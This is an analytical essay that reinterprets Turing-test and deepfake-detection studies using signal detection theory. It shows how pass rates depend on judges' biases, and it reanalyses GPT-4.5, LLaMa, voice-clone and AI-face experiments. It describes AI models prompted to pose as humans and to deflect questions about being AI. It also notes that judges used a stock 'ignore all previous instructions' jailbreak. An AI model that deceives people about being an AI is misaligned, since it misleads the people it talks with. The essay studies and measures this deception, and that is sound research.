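A 50% pass mark can pass an AI that judges can distinguish from humans and fail one that they can't. If trusting judges label humans as human 90% of the time and the AI as human 75% of the time, the AI passes, although d′ is 0.61. If suspicious judges label both as human 30% of the time, the AI fails, although d′ is 0.

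Jones and Bergen disclose the shortfall, giving the 67% for humans in the same sentence of their abstract as the 54% for GPT-4. They defend the 50% mark as better justified than the 30% taken from Turing's prediction, because at 50% judges are no better than chance at identifying machines. That is right in a narrow sense, since judges who met GPT-4 were correct 46% of the time. But judges recognised 67% of the humans, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With equal numbers of humans and GPT-4 witnesses, 55% of the judges' "human" verdicts and 58% of their "AI" verdicts would be right, which is slightly better than guessing.

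The paper also points to ELIZA, which judges called human 22% of the time. Judges clicking at random would have called it human half the time, so the result shows that they were paying attention. But it only shows that they could notice a large difference, and GPT-4's difference from humans was small.

They had been more cautious about the website. They noted that a witness who said nothing might reach 50% if interrogators guessed at random, called the human rate a stricter standard, and described the results as "ambiguous". They also worried that this standard might be unfair, since the AI has to deceive while a human only has to be honest. That objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but the reason the AI falls short doesn't matter if we want to know whether people can tell it from a human.

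The 50% mark is still in use. *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tests AI systems that hold spoken conversations, cites Jones and Bergen and treats a success rate above 0.5 as suggesting that people can't distinguish the system from a human. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) is an even clearer example. After a communication game with one partner, 84% of people who had played with a human believed their partner was human, compared with 59% for an AI with a humanlike prompt and 12% for one with a default prompt. The paper describes the 59% as no different from random guessing, but also reports that it was significantly below the 84% for humans, a rate that guessing would not produce.

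| AI partner | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in "Human or Not?" | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Humanlike AI in the communication game | 84% | 59% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 on the 2023 website (Dragon) | 66% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |

The AI with the highest pass rate in the table was easier to tell from humans than GPT-4 was in either experiment. It passed more often because its judges were more inclined to say that any partner, human or AI, was human.

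### AI teammates that nobody had announced

In all of these games except the communication game, people knew from the start that they were there to spot an AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, from May 2026, describes an experiment without that warning. Its 786 participants worked in groups of three, with zero, one or two AI agents in each. They had ten minutes of text chat to rank survival gear after a plane crash, settle a dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot. The agents wrote short, casual messages with occasional mistakes and were told to deflect questions about being an AI. Some were supportive and others contrarian. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

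Participants judged 217 of 685 AI teammates (31.7%) and 245 of 887 human teammates (27.6%) to be AI. The researchers calculated a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, and concluded that participants did no better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones. The interval only just includes zero, so it is quite possible that participants had a small ability to tell them apart.

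The researchers measured leaning with β, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. A value of 1 means no leaning, and they describe their value of 1.065 as a slight tendency to answer "human". But the tendency was more than slight, since participants said "AI" in 29% of their judgments when 44% concerned AIs. When d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 almost wherever the cut-off lies, because its logarithm is proportional to d′. The criterion, c, does not have this problem, and it is −0.54 for the same figures.

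Participants chose "not sure" in 257 of the 1,572 judgments. The researchers say they excluded these answers, but they calculated their rates by dividing by all 685 and all 887 judgments, which is equivalent to counting "not sure" as "human". The table shows the rates when "not sure" answers are treated in other ways.

| Treatment of "not sure" | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | d′ | c |
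|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "human" (published d′) | 72% | 68% | 0.12 | −0.54 |
| Left out | 67% | 62% | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 56% | 52% | 0.09 | −0.10 |

The AI's pass rate ranges from 52% to 68% depending on how "not sure" answers are counted, but the estimate of participants' ability to tell AIs from humans barely changes, because they were unsure about both about equally often (16% for AIs and 17% for humans). If they had been unsure mainly about AIs, dropping those answers would have discarded cases in which people had some suspicion. Keeping all three answers in order, with "not sure" in the middle, gives an area under the ROC curve of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

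*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), by contrast, asked people to rate written self-presentations on a five-point scale and counted "not sure" as suspicion, along with the two "AI" answers. Pass rates from experiments that treat doubt differently shouldn't be compared directly.

The participants' other ratings suggest that they did notice a difference between human and AI teammates. On a seven-point scale of humanness, they gave humans an average of 5.40 and AIs 5.10, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance. Disagreeable agents don't explain this gap, since even the supportive ones averaged only 5.16.

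### Could a few good judges be hidden in the average?

These chats contained enough cues for a good judge to identify the AI. A statistical model using measures of each teammate's language and timing did so in 95% of 149 groups with two humans and one AI. To see whether some participants could also identify the AI, the researchers calculated a separate d′ for each person. The mean was −0.01, and they concluded that people were uniformly poor at the task.

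The data can't support that conclusion, because each participant judged only two teammates. With the correction for rates of 0% and 100%, someone who judged one AI and one human scores 1.35 for calling only the AI "AI", −1.35 for calling only the human "AI", and zero otherwise. A person who says "AI" at random three times in ten will score 1.35 about a fifth of the time, so these scores can't be used to separate skill from luck. Fewer than half of the participants even had one teammate of each kind. The rest judged two AIs or two humans, so their answers don't measure how well they can tell an AI from a human. Scores this crude would also hide most of any link with AI literacy, so the lack of a clear correlation isn't very informative.

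The overall figures could reflect a few excellent judges or, equally well, a very slight ability in everyone. If 4% of participants identified every teammate correctly and the rest guessed, participants would answer "AI" about 4 percentage points more often for AIs than for humans, which is what the researchers found. In the groups with two humans and one AI, the gap was close to zero. That counts slightly against the idea of a few excellent judges, but the confidence intervals there are wide. Each participant would have to judge many more teammates to show which explanation is right.

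### Close to ordinary life, but at the mercy of expectations

The main strength of the one-partner design is that it resembles life online. A person who gets a message on a dating site or argues with an account on a forum sees one stranger, with no verified human for comparison. How many people an AI could fool there depends partly on how trusting they are. The pass rate includes the effect of that trust, which a side-by-side test largely removes.

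The undisclosed teammates come closest to this situation. Jones and Bergen argue that their results probably set a lower bound on deception in everyday settings, where people aren't looking for it. That is plausible, since unsuspicious people ask fewer probing questions and have less reason to say "AI". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a group chat in which 17 humans and 19 language models were all both judges and witnesses. Even in the teammate experiment, people are unsuspecting only during the chat, because they learn that a teammate might have been an AI when they are asked a question with "AI" among its possible answers.

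Expectations strongly affect pass rates, so a test's pass rate applies to everyday life only if people there have expectations similar to the participants'. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), 1,060 people chatted with language models introduced to them as AI agents. Afterwards, 90% said they believed their partner was an AI, 2% said a human and 8% couldn't tell. Participants who had heard nothing about AI teammates judged 32% of their AI teammates to be AI and 52% to be human. The models and tasks also differed, so the introduction may not explain the whole gap, but the 2% pass rate is weak evidence of how human the models seemed.

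Judges also form unintended expectations about who their next partner will be. Jones and Bergen's website often had too few humans online, so some judges met one AI after another and began to assume that the next witness would be an AI. The researchers removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been AIs, but thought that some bias probably remained. Jannai and colleagues write that their players knew their partner would be an AI at least half the time, but the published percentages imply that about 38% of partners were AIs.

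Including human witnesses lets researchers estimate how well participants tell humans from machines despite these expectations, but not what the pass rate would be among people with different expectations. A test without human witnesses allows neither estimate. Rahimov and colleagues found that people correctly identified an AI with a humanlike persona in 44% of one-window chats, and in 71% of games with a human in a second window. They attribute the higher rate to the richer test, which was also longer and paid a bonus for correct answers. But every partner in the one-window chats was an AI, so participants could have scored 71% there by being more suspicious, without being any better at telling humans from machines.

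## Imitation games with a human and a machine side by side

Turing's interrogator faced a human and a machine at the same time. Researchers now call this a three-party Turing test, after the judge and the two witnesses. It needs its own formula for converting results into d′.

### From the win rate to d′

As before, impressions of humans and of AIs form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are d′ apart. A judge who compares two witnesses picks the one that seemed more human, so the verdict is right whenever the impression of the human minus the impression of the AI is greater than zero.

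If the two impressions are independent, this difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is d′. Variances add, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The share of that curve above zero is the share of correct verdicts:

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

The function Φ is the reverse of z and converts a distance in standard deviations into a percentage. Turning the formula round gives

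d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives the same figure for people who don't favour either option. The AI wins whenever the judge is wrong, so its win rate is 100% minus the judge's percentage correct. d′ is 0 when the win rate is 50% and negative when it is higher.

When a judge compares two witnesses side by side, a general lean towards answering "human" or "AI" cancels out. If an alarming article makes every witness seem a little less human, both impressions fall by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. With one partner at a time, a d′ of 0.34 was compatible with pass rates from 12% to 80%, depending on the judge's cut-off for answering "human". Side by side, all of those judges should choose the AI as the human about 40% of the time. But the comparison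 removes only biases that affect both witnesses equally. A judge who believes that AIs never swear will still be too ready to take an AI that swears for a human.

Exactly one witness wins each game, so the human's and the AI's win rates add up to 100% and can be equal only at 50%. This makes 50% a meaningful benchmark here, but not in tests where judges meet a single partner. Giunti (2025) also draws this distinction in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*.

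*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* contrasts the criterion bias of single-stimulus designs with the position bias that remains in forced choice. In a chat experiment, judges might favour the left-hand window or the first partner. Suppose d′ is 1 and a judge favours the left by one standard deviation. The judge will be right 92% of the time when the human is on the left and 50% when the human is on the right. The average is 71%, which the formula would convert to a d′ of only 0.79. Swapping sides at random keeps the bias from helping either witness, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%, where the AI looks indistinguishable from the human. Researchers can correct for this by applying z to the share of correct judgements for each side separately, adding the two results and dividing by √2.

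Position bias is common in laboratory work on perception. The simple model implies equal accuracy in both positions, but *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) notes that real data often violate this. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalysed seventeen experiments and ran one of their own. They found little evidence that forced choice is free of bias, and their own data contradicted the √2 rule. Although they studied vision rather than conversation, a d′ from one design is at best a rough guide to results in the other.

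### Two models against students and online workers

The 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May. They first ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge typed to both witnesses in a split screen for up to five minutes, chose the human and got no feedback. This produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. (The transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has reused 557 pairs of them to test AI judges.)

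Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with two prompts each. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included the game's instructions and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to be an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, whereas the human witnesses went through no such selection. ELIZA and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt served as weaker opponents. The d′ values below follow from the published wins and losses.

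| AI witness | Win rate, students | d′ | Win rate, Prolific | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | −0.71 | 76% | −0.98 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 0.16 | 65% | −0.54 |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 0.89 | 47% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 0.84 | 42% | 0.28 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 1.28 | 27% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 1.37 | 25% | 0.94 |

GPT-4.5's overall win rate of 73% gives a d′ of about −0.87, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to −1.1. Anyone who collected the judges' verdicts and reversed every one would have identified the AI in 73% of games. The bots in "Human or Not?" had a d′ of +0.87, so by this measure GPT-4.5 was as far from the human witnesses as those fairly detectable bots, in the opposite direction. "Judged more human" describes the result, and "indistinguishable" doesn't. (Language models can make the same kind of error: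 GPT-4 scored −1.11 when Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked it to pick the human-written one of two answers.)

The figure describes the judges as a group, since each of them met GPT-4.5 with its persona only once. If every judge either guessed at random or reliably mistook the AI for the human, about 46% reliably mistook it. If some judges reliably identified the AI, the share who reliably mistook it for the human must have been larger.

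LLaMa's overall win rate of 56%, which looks closest to a tie, describes neither group of participants well. Prolific workers chose LLaMa over the human significantly more than half the time, while students chose it slightly less than half the time. This 19-point difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Among students, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, which is consistent with a true tie but also with LLaMa being as detectable as GPT-4 was in one-partner chats.

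### What ELIZA's losses prove

A win rate near 50% could mean that the AI is very good or that the judges aren't trying. If a judge always clicks on the left-hand window, any AI will win half of its games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule out careless judging, and its win rate of 23% was well below half in both groups.

The ELIZA check limits how much careless judging there could have been, but doesn't rule it out. If some judges guessed at random and all the others spotted ELIZA, 46% of the judges would have been guessing. The real share was probably smaller, because some judges chose ELIZA as the human after finding it sarcastic or rude, which didn't fit their idea of an AI. Random guessing moves every win rate towards 50%, so careless judges could make a detectable AI appear to tie with humans. They can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, which would have been higher without them.

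GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable. This is hard to explain if the test measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures human-likeness, specifically how much a witness resembles the judge's idea of a human and differs from the judge's idea of an AI.

The judges' questions fit this view. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, probed the witness's opinions, feelings or humour in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experiences, and most often right when they typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These last two tactics were rare, and perhaps only the sharper judges thought of them. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for their verdicts was that the witness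 didn't know something an AI would know.

### Is 73% a pass?

Jones and Bergen count a win rate as a pass if it isn't significantly below 50%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a Finnish test of 36 games, also treats a near-even split as a pass. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, an AI that won every game would pass too. They argue that the test measures whether a judge can reliably pick out the human, and a judge who picks the AI three times in four can't. They concede that an AI that differs so much from real people might, in one sense, fail a test of indistinguishability, but they reply that people also differ from one another. If two humans competed for the judge's vote, one might win most of the time because of personality or phrasing, and nobody would call the winner inhuman.

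A d′ of −0.87 means that GPT-4.5's average impression was 0.87 standard deviations above the human average. If all the spread in the human curve came from lasting differences between people, about 19% of the human witnesses would do at least as well as GPT-4.5. Fewer would if some of the spread came from luck in particular conversations. An AI that wins 73% of its games may therefore be within the human range.

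A machine that judges pick as the human 73% of the time would still be distinguishable from a person, which matters once judges get feedback. A judge who learned the answer after each round might notice that the slangy introvert was usually the machine, and start voting the other way. If d′ were truly zero, judges would have nothing to learn from feedback. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift as people's expectations change, and they propose giving judges practice with feedback in future work. Until someone tries it, we don't know how long the 73% would last. But for a person who has no feedback and is deciding which of two strangers to trust, a machine that wins 73% of the time is a bigger problem than one that wins half the time.

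Jones and Bergen's answer to the charge of "cheap tricks" is less convincing. They accept that style matters, since linguistic style was the most common reason for a verdict, but argue that a model can't succeed by tricks alone because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. A trick can still achieve that if the real people aren't using it. Jones and Bergen concede this when they say that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

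### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To see whether judges needed more time, Jones and Bergen ran 396 further games with 205 Prolific participants. Every game lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games (d′ = −0.33), LLaMa 56% of 151 (d′ = −0.20) and ELIZA 17% of 95 (d′ = 1.36). GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50% after correction for multiple tests.

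Jones and Bergen conclude that the original findings were not an artefact of time pressure. This is right by their own criterion, since neither model's win rate fell below 50%, but the extra time may still have helped the judges. The cleanest comparison is for LLaMa, because the model, the persona and the source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.11). The drop from 76% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but the model changed along with the time limit.

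If more time helps judges identify the AI, a win rate that starts at 76% has to pass through 50% as it falls. At that point, judges who are starting to recognize the AI will produce the same win rate as judges who can't tell it from a human. A single win rate of about 50% is therefore weak evidence that an AI is indistinguishable from a human, unless the rate stays there when judges get more time or practice.

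### What one-partner chats predict

The forced-choice rule can be used to test whether the two designs agree. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 in the 2024 one-partner experiment predicts a win rate of about 40% in side-by-side games, with a range of 31% to 50% given the uncertainty in d′. Jones and Bergen didn't include GPT-4 with its persona in the side-by-side games, so this prediction can't be checked directly, but ELIZA took part in both designs. Its one-partner d′ of 1.21 predicts a win rate of 20%, and it won 47 of its 228 side-by-side games (21%). The agreement is encouraging for the theory, though it is partly luck, since the prediction could easily be off by seven or eight points.

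Other side-by-side tests of GPT-4 and its close relatives have produced much lower win rates than 40%.

| AI witness | Judges right | Win rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with persona (prediction) | 59.5% | 40% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 98 of 125 | 22% | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp | 9 of 10 | 10% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit | 36 of 37 | 3% | 2.7 |

Restrepo Echavarría ran the WhatsApp games and concluded in a 2025 paper that ChatGPT-4 does not pass. Judges had seven-minute chats with the two witnesses, one after the other. Giunti disputes the conclusion, partly on statistical grounds, and ten games are indeed very few. They are enough to rule out pure guessing, which would produce at least nine correct answers only about 1% of the time, but not to estimate d′ precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.9, which includes GPT-4's 0.34.

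The result for GPT-4-Turbo is much harder to reconcile with the prediction. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, with a warm-up and no time limit. All but one of 37 judges identified the machine. Even the lower end of the interval for d′ is about 1.5, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Temtsin and colleagues thought the finding might extend to other language models, and that such a test might not be worth repeating for several more generations. GPT-4.5's results don't support this, at least for games of five or fifteen minutes.

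### Why the win rates differ so much

The prompt is the best-documented cause. Replacing the minimal prompt with a persona raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36% to 73%, a shift in d′ of about 1.4, and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%, a shift of about 0.6. GPT-4o won only 22% of its side-by-side games with the minimal prompt, but Jones and Bergen report a pass rate of 77% with a persona in one-partner chats. These two figures can't be compared directly because the design changed as well as the prompt, but the prompt probably accounts for much of the difference. Judges in the WhatsApp games said they had recognised ChatGPT-4 because its answers were more intelligent than the human's. A persona that makes a model sound casual and a little ignorant removes that clue. For GPT-4-Turbo, a gain as large as GPT-4.5's would close more than half of the gap between a d′ of 2.7 and one of 0.34.

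Unlimited time probably accounts for some of the rest. In the five-minute games with LLaMa, judges who played longer were right more often, but they chose when to stop, and a hard case may keep a judge talking longer. The fifteen-minute games suggest that the effect is moderate at most. Nobody has shown what effect an hour would have, though Jones and Bergen expect that games of an hour or more might be a more demanding test.

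A third possibility is that direct comparison helps judges by more than the √2 in the formula. A judge who asks both witnesses the same odd question can see that one answer is lively and the other reads like an encyclopedia. But in a five-minute game, each witness gets only half of the judge's attention. These two effects seem to cancel out for ELIZA, whose win rate was close to the prediction. Judges spot ELIZA quickly, though, and comparison may matter more for an AI with subtler faults.

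An AI's win rate also depends on how hard the human witnesses try. It reflects only the difference between how human the two witnesses seem, so it rises by the same amount whether the AI becomes more convincing or a bored human becomes less so. Jones and Bergen's student participants played for course credit, and Jones and Bergen leave the question of extra incentives to future work.

All six AI witnesses did worse against students than against Prolific workers, by 0.3 to 0.8 in d′. The students may have been better judges, since Jones and Bergen found that they were more accurate with nearly every line of questioning. But the students were also each other's witnesses, and they could show they were human by using campus slang or naming the best place for lunch. Because each group supplied both the judges and the human witnesses, we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judging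 and how much from more convincing witnesses. Pairing student judges with Prolific witnesses, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

### Comparing the machine with a human impersonator

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the man–woman game, which was Turing's own baseline. The verdicts split 43% to 57%, close to chance, so judges had difficulty telling the men from the women. To match the "as often" in Turing's question, GPT-4-Turbo would have had to fool about half the judges, but it fooled only one in 37.

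In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, the impersonator pretends to be someone the judge knows. The judge, the impersonator and the genuine person shared a chat room for up to ten minutes and had to plan something together, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In the games without a machine, a correct verdict earned the judge and the genuine person $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Human impersonators succeeded in 13 of 30 rounds (43%). The AI system, impersonating one of the researchers, succeeded in 7 of 20 (35%).

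By Turing's wording, the 35% should be compared with the 43%, not with 50%. Reliably detecting that 8-point gap would take more than 500 rounds of each kind. The comparison is also uneven because the researcher whom the system impersonated had to keep up two chats at once and earned nothing for winning. This may have made him less convincing than the genuine players in the all-human games.

The system beat a friend's imitation of someone in seven of ten rounds, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this is not the same as beating the real person or being indistinguishable from that person. Judges often recognised the system because it overdid the imitation. They complained of too many emojis and of a favourite phrase that came up too early in the chat. One noticed that the system hadn't reacted to being called incompetent, when the real man would have pushed back.

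Nobody had told the judges that a machine might be playing, and when asked afterwards, only six of the twenty said they had suspected it. They had also known the researcher for two to thirteen years, so their verdicts can't be compared with those of strangers in a five-minute chat. The experiment lacks a game in which one friend impersonates the researcher, playing against the researcher himself, while another friend judges. The impersonator's success rate would be the human benchmark that the system's 35% has to match.

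## Judging recorded faces, voices and images

Researchers can control what recorded voices and photographs contain and collect many judgments of each one. In most of these experiments, people say whether each item is real or AI-generated, one item at a time. H is the share of real items they call real, and F is the share of AI items they call real. The published d′ is usually an average of individual scores, which can differ somewhat from the d′ we calculate from the group's rates.

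### Generic voices and clones

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played UK listeners a mix of sentences read by 40 human speakers and sentences generated by AI voices made with ElevenLabs tools. One group of 50 listeners heard generic AI voices, which matched the human speakers only in sex, accent and rough age. Another 50 heard clones of the 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of recordings.

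| AI voices in the test | Humans called human (H) | AI called human (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | −0.38 |
| Clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |

A d′ of 1.30 corresponds to picking the human out of a pair about 82% of the time, so the generic voices were fairly easy to spot. The 0.10 for clones was not significantly different from zero, but people can probably hear a slight difference. In a later test with all three kinds of voice, Lavan and colleagues found a d′ of 0.13 for clones, which was just significant. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a d′ of 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.27, for 172 people who judged the same human and cloned recordings. That still corresponds to picking the human out of a pair only about 56% of the time.

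The human recordings were identical in both groups, yet listeners called 81% of them human alongside generic voices and 62% alongside clones. The cut-off was 0.88 standard deviations below the average human voice in the generic-voice group and 0.31 below it in the clone group. The two values of c hardly show this difference because, as with ELIZA, a less convincing AI shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. Lavan and colleagues suggest that human voices sound more real next to poor imitations, or that good imitations make listeners doubt themselves. In either case, a human baseline can't be taken from another test. Comparing the clones' 58% with the 81% would put them 23 points below humans, but the gap within their own test was 4 points.

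(In the test with all three kinds of voice, listeners called 72% of the humans and 39% of the generic voices human. The published d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices doesn't fit these rates, which give about 0.86.)

### Faces that look more real than real ones

*Hyperrealism* is the finding that people call AI faces real more often than they call real faces real. The name comes from *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 124 White Americans viewed White faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns by training one network to make images and another to detect them. Participants judged 66% of the AI faces and 51% of the real ones to be human, and their average d′ was −0.49.

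A lenient cut-off alone can't explain this result, because it would have raised the rate for real faces to 66% too. A higher rate for the AI faces normally means that the average AI face looked more human than the average real one. As in the chats with GPT-4.5, people were responding to a real difference but attaching the wrong labels.

The one exception is when AI faces vary less than real ones, which makes their curve narrower. A cut-off below the average then excludes a larger share of real faces than of AI faces, even if the two averages are equal. But Miller's participants called almost exactly half of the real faces human, so their cut-off was very close to the human average. With equal averages, the AI curve would have to be about fifteen times narrower than the human one for participants to call 66% of the AI faces human, which is not credible.

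Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with *face-space* theory, which treats each face as a point whose distance from the centre shows how much it differs from the average face. Most real faces lie near the centre, and a generator trained on them may produce common features even more often. Typical faces seem familiar, which people may take as a sign that they are real. A computer model accurately separated real from generated faces using the same attributes that misled people, so those attributes did help to distinguish them. In the UNSW news release *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Amy Dawel, one of the same researchers, says the best AI faces are given away by what is "too right". However, Ivory and colleagues cite newer work in which closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real a synthetic face looked.

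Later studies show that hyperrealism is not a general property of AI faces. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for images of invented people who resembled those in real photographs. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) used faces from a commercial website and cropped every picture to a grey oval without hair. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly. Firefly and ChatGPT's image generator both relied on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture.

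| AI faces | Real called real (H) | AI called real (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Kramer and colleagues) | 58% | 72% | −0.50 |
| StyleGAN2, White faces (Miller and colleagues) | 51% | 66% | −0.49 |
| Commercial website, cropped (Sulimani and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | 0.76 (from the rates) |
| Adobe Firefly (Ivory and colleagues) | 74% | 43% | 0.85 |

The type of generator alone doesn't explain why the results differ, since diffusion models produced both the lowest and the highest d′ in the table. Race alone doesn't explain it either. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found hyperrealism for White faces but not for others, and StyleGAN2 was trained mainly on White faces. But Kramer found hyperrealism with faces evenly divided among four ethnic groups, and Sulimani found none with only White faces.

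How researchers prepare the images and the judges may matter more. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each AI image to match its photograph, which removed some clues. Ivory and colleagues first showed participants labelled examples and gave them feedback on a few practice items. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with the same faces, so the cause of the differences is uncertain.

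### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Some face researchers use "two-alternative forced choice" for any question with two permitted answers, not only for a choice between two items. Miller and colleagues and Kramer and colleagues both use the term for tasks in which people judged a single face as "real" or "AI". The distinction affects how d′ is calculated. Someone who has no bias toward either answer and gets 76% right has a d′ of 2 × z(76%) = 1.41 with single items, but √2 × z(76%) = 1.0 with pairs.

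It also changes what counts as chance. Miller and colleagues compared their 66% with 50% instead of with the rate for real faces, but that rate was 51%, so their conclusion still holds. Sulimani and colleagues did run a two-alternative task, but participants had to say which of two faces they had seen before, so the results measure memory rather than the ability to spot AI faces.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used both designs in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They call the single-face test "forced choice" and the paired test "two-alternative forced choice". The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2. Some participants were *super-recognisers*, people with exceptional scores on tests of recognising and matching faces. Others were paid online workers or unpaid volunteers with ordinary scores. The table reverses the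 sign of the published criterion, so negative values again mean that participants leaned towards answering "real".

| Group | d′, single faces | c, single faces | Correct with pairs | d′, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | −0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Online workers | −0.49 | −0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Volunteers | −0.47 | −0.38 | 42% | −0.31 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 0.74 | +0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |
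| Online workers, trained | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |

When shown an AI face paired with a real one, the untrained online workers and volunteers took the AI face for the real one 58% of the time. This is strong evidence of hyperrealism, because neither a general tendency to answer "real" nor a difference in the width of the curves could produce it. If the two curves had the same average, people would choose each face equally often.

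Untrained super-recognisers leaned the same way as everyone else but had higher sensitivity. Their sensitivity was still only zero, so they could not tell real faces from generated ones either. They did better in *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, where 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated volunteers by 7%. Their advantage was therefore about half as large against the motivated group. Gray and colleagues attribute the weaker performance in their own study to the newer generator. UNSW adds that some people without exceptional face recognition beat some super-recognisers, so the label is an uncertain guide to who will be good at spotting generated faces.

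### When training only makes people suspicious

A course that teaches people to distrust every picture will help them catch more fakes, but they will also misjudge more real pictures. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer catches 69% of fakes and recognises 69% of real pictures. If the course moves their criterion to +0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged, they will catch 84% of fakes but recognise only 50% of real pictures. An evaluator who tested only fakes would report a 15-point improvement, even though the person had become no better at telling fakes from real pictures.

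Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, gave 95 people a lesson on examining faces part by part and looking for flaws, while 89 others were offered a coffee break. Each person judged 16 faces before the lesson or break and 16 after it.

| Second half of the test | Fakes caught | Real faces recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a coffee break | 58% | 78% | 0.99 | −0.29 |
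| After training | 79% | 63% | 1.15 | +0.24 |

The d′ and c in the table are calculated from the published rates. The trained group caught 21 percentage points more of the fakes than the other group, but its d′ was only 0.16 higher, while its criterion was 0.53 further towards answering "AI". Its overall accuracy was 71%, against 68% for the other group, which was not a significant difference.

The overall figures hide one gain from training. People in both groups caught nearly all the faces from a diffusion model, so there was little left to learn. For the GAN faces, d′ was about 0.08 after the break and 0.67 after training. That gain rests on only four GAN faces in the second half, but it shows that combining results for easy and hard fakes can hide learning. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) may be a clearer example of training that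 increases suspicion alone, because, according to Ivory and colleagues, it made people more sceptical without improving their classifications.

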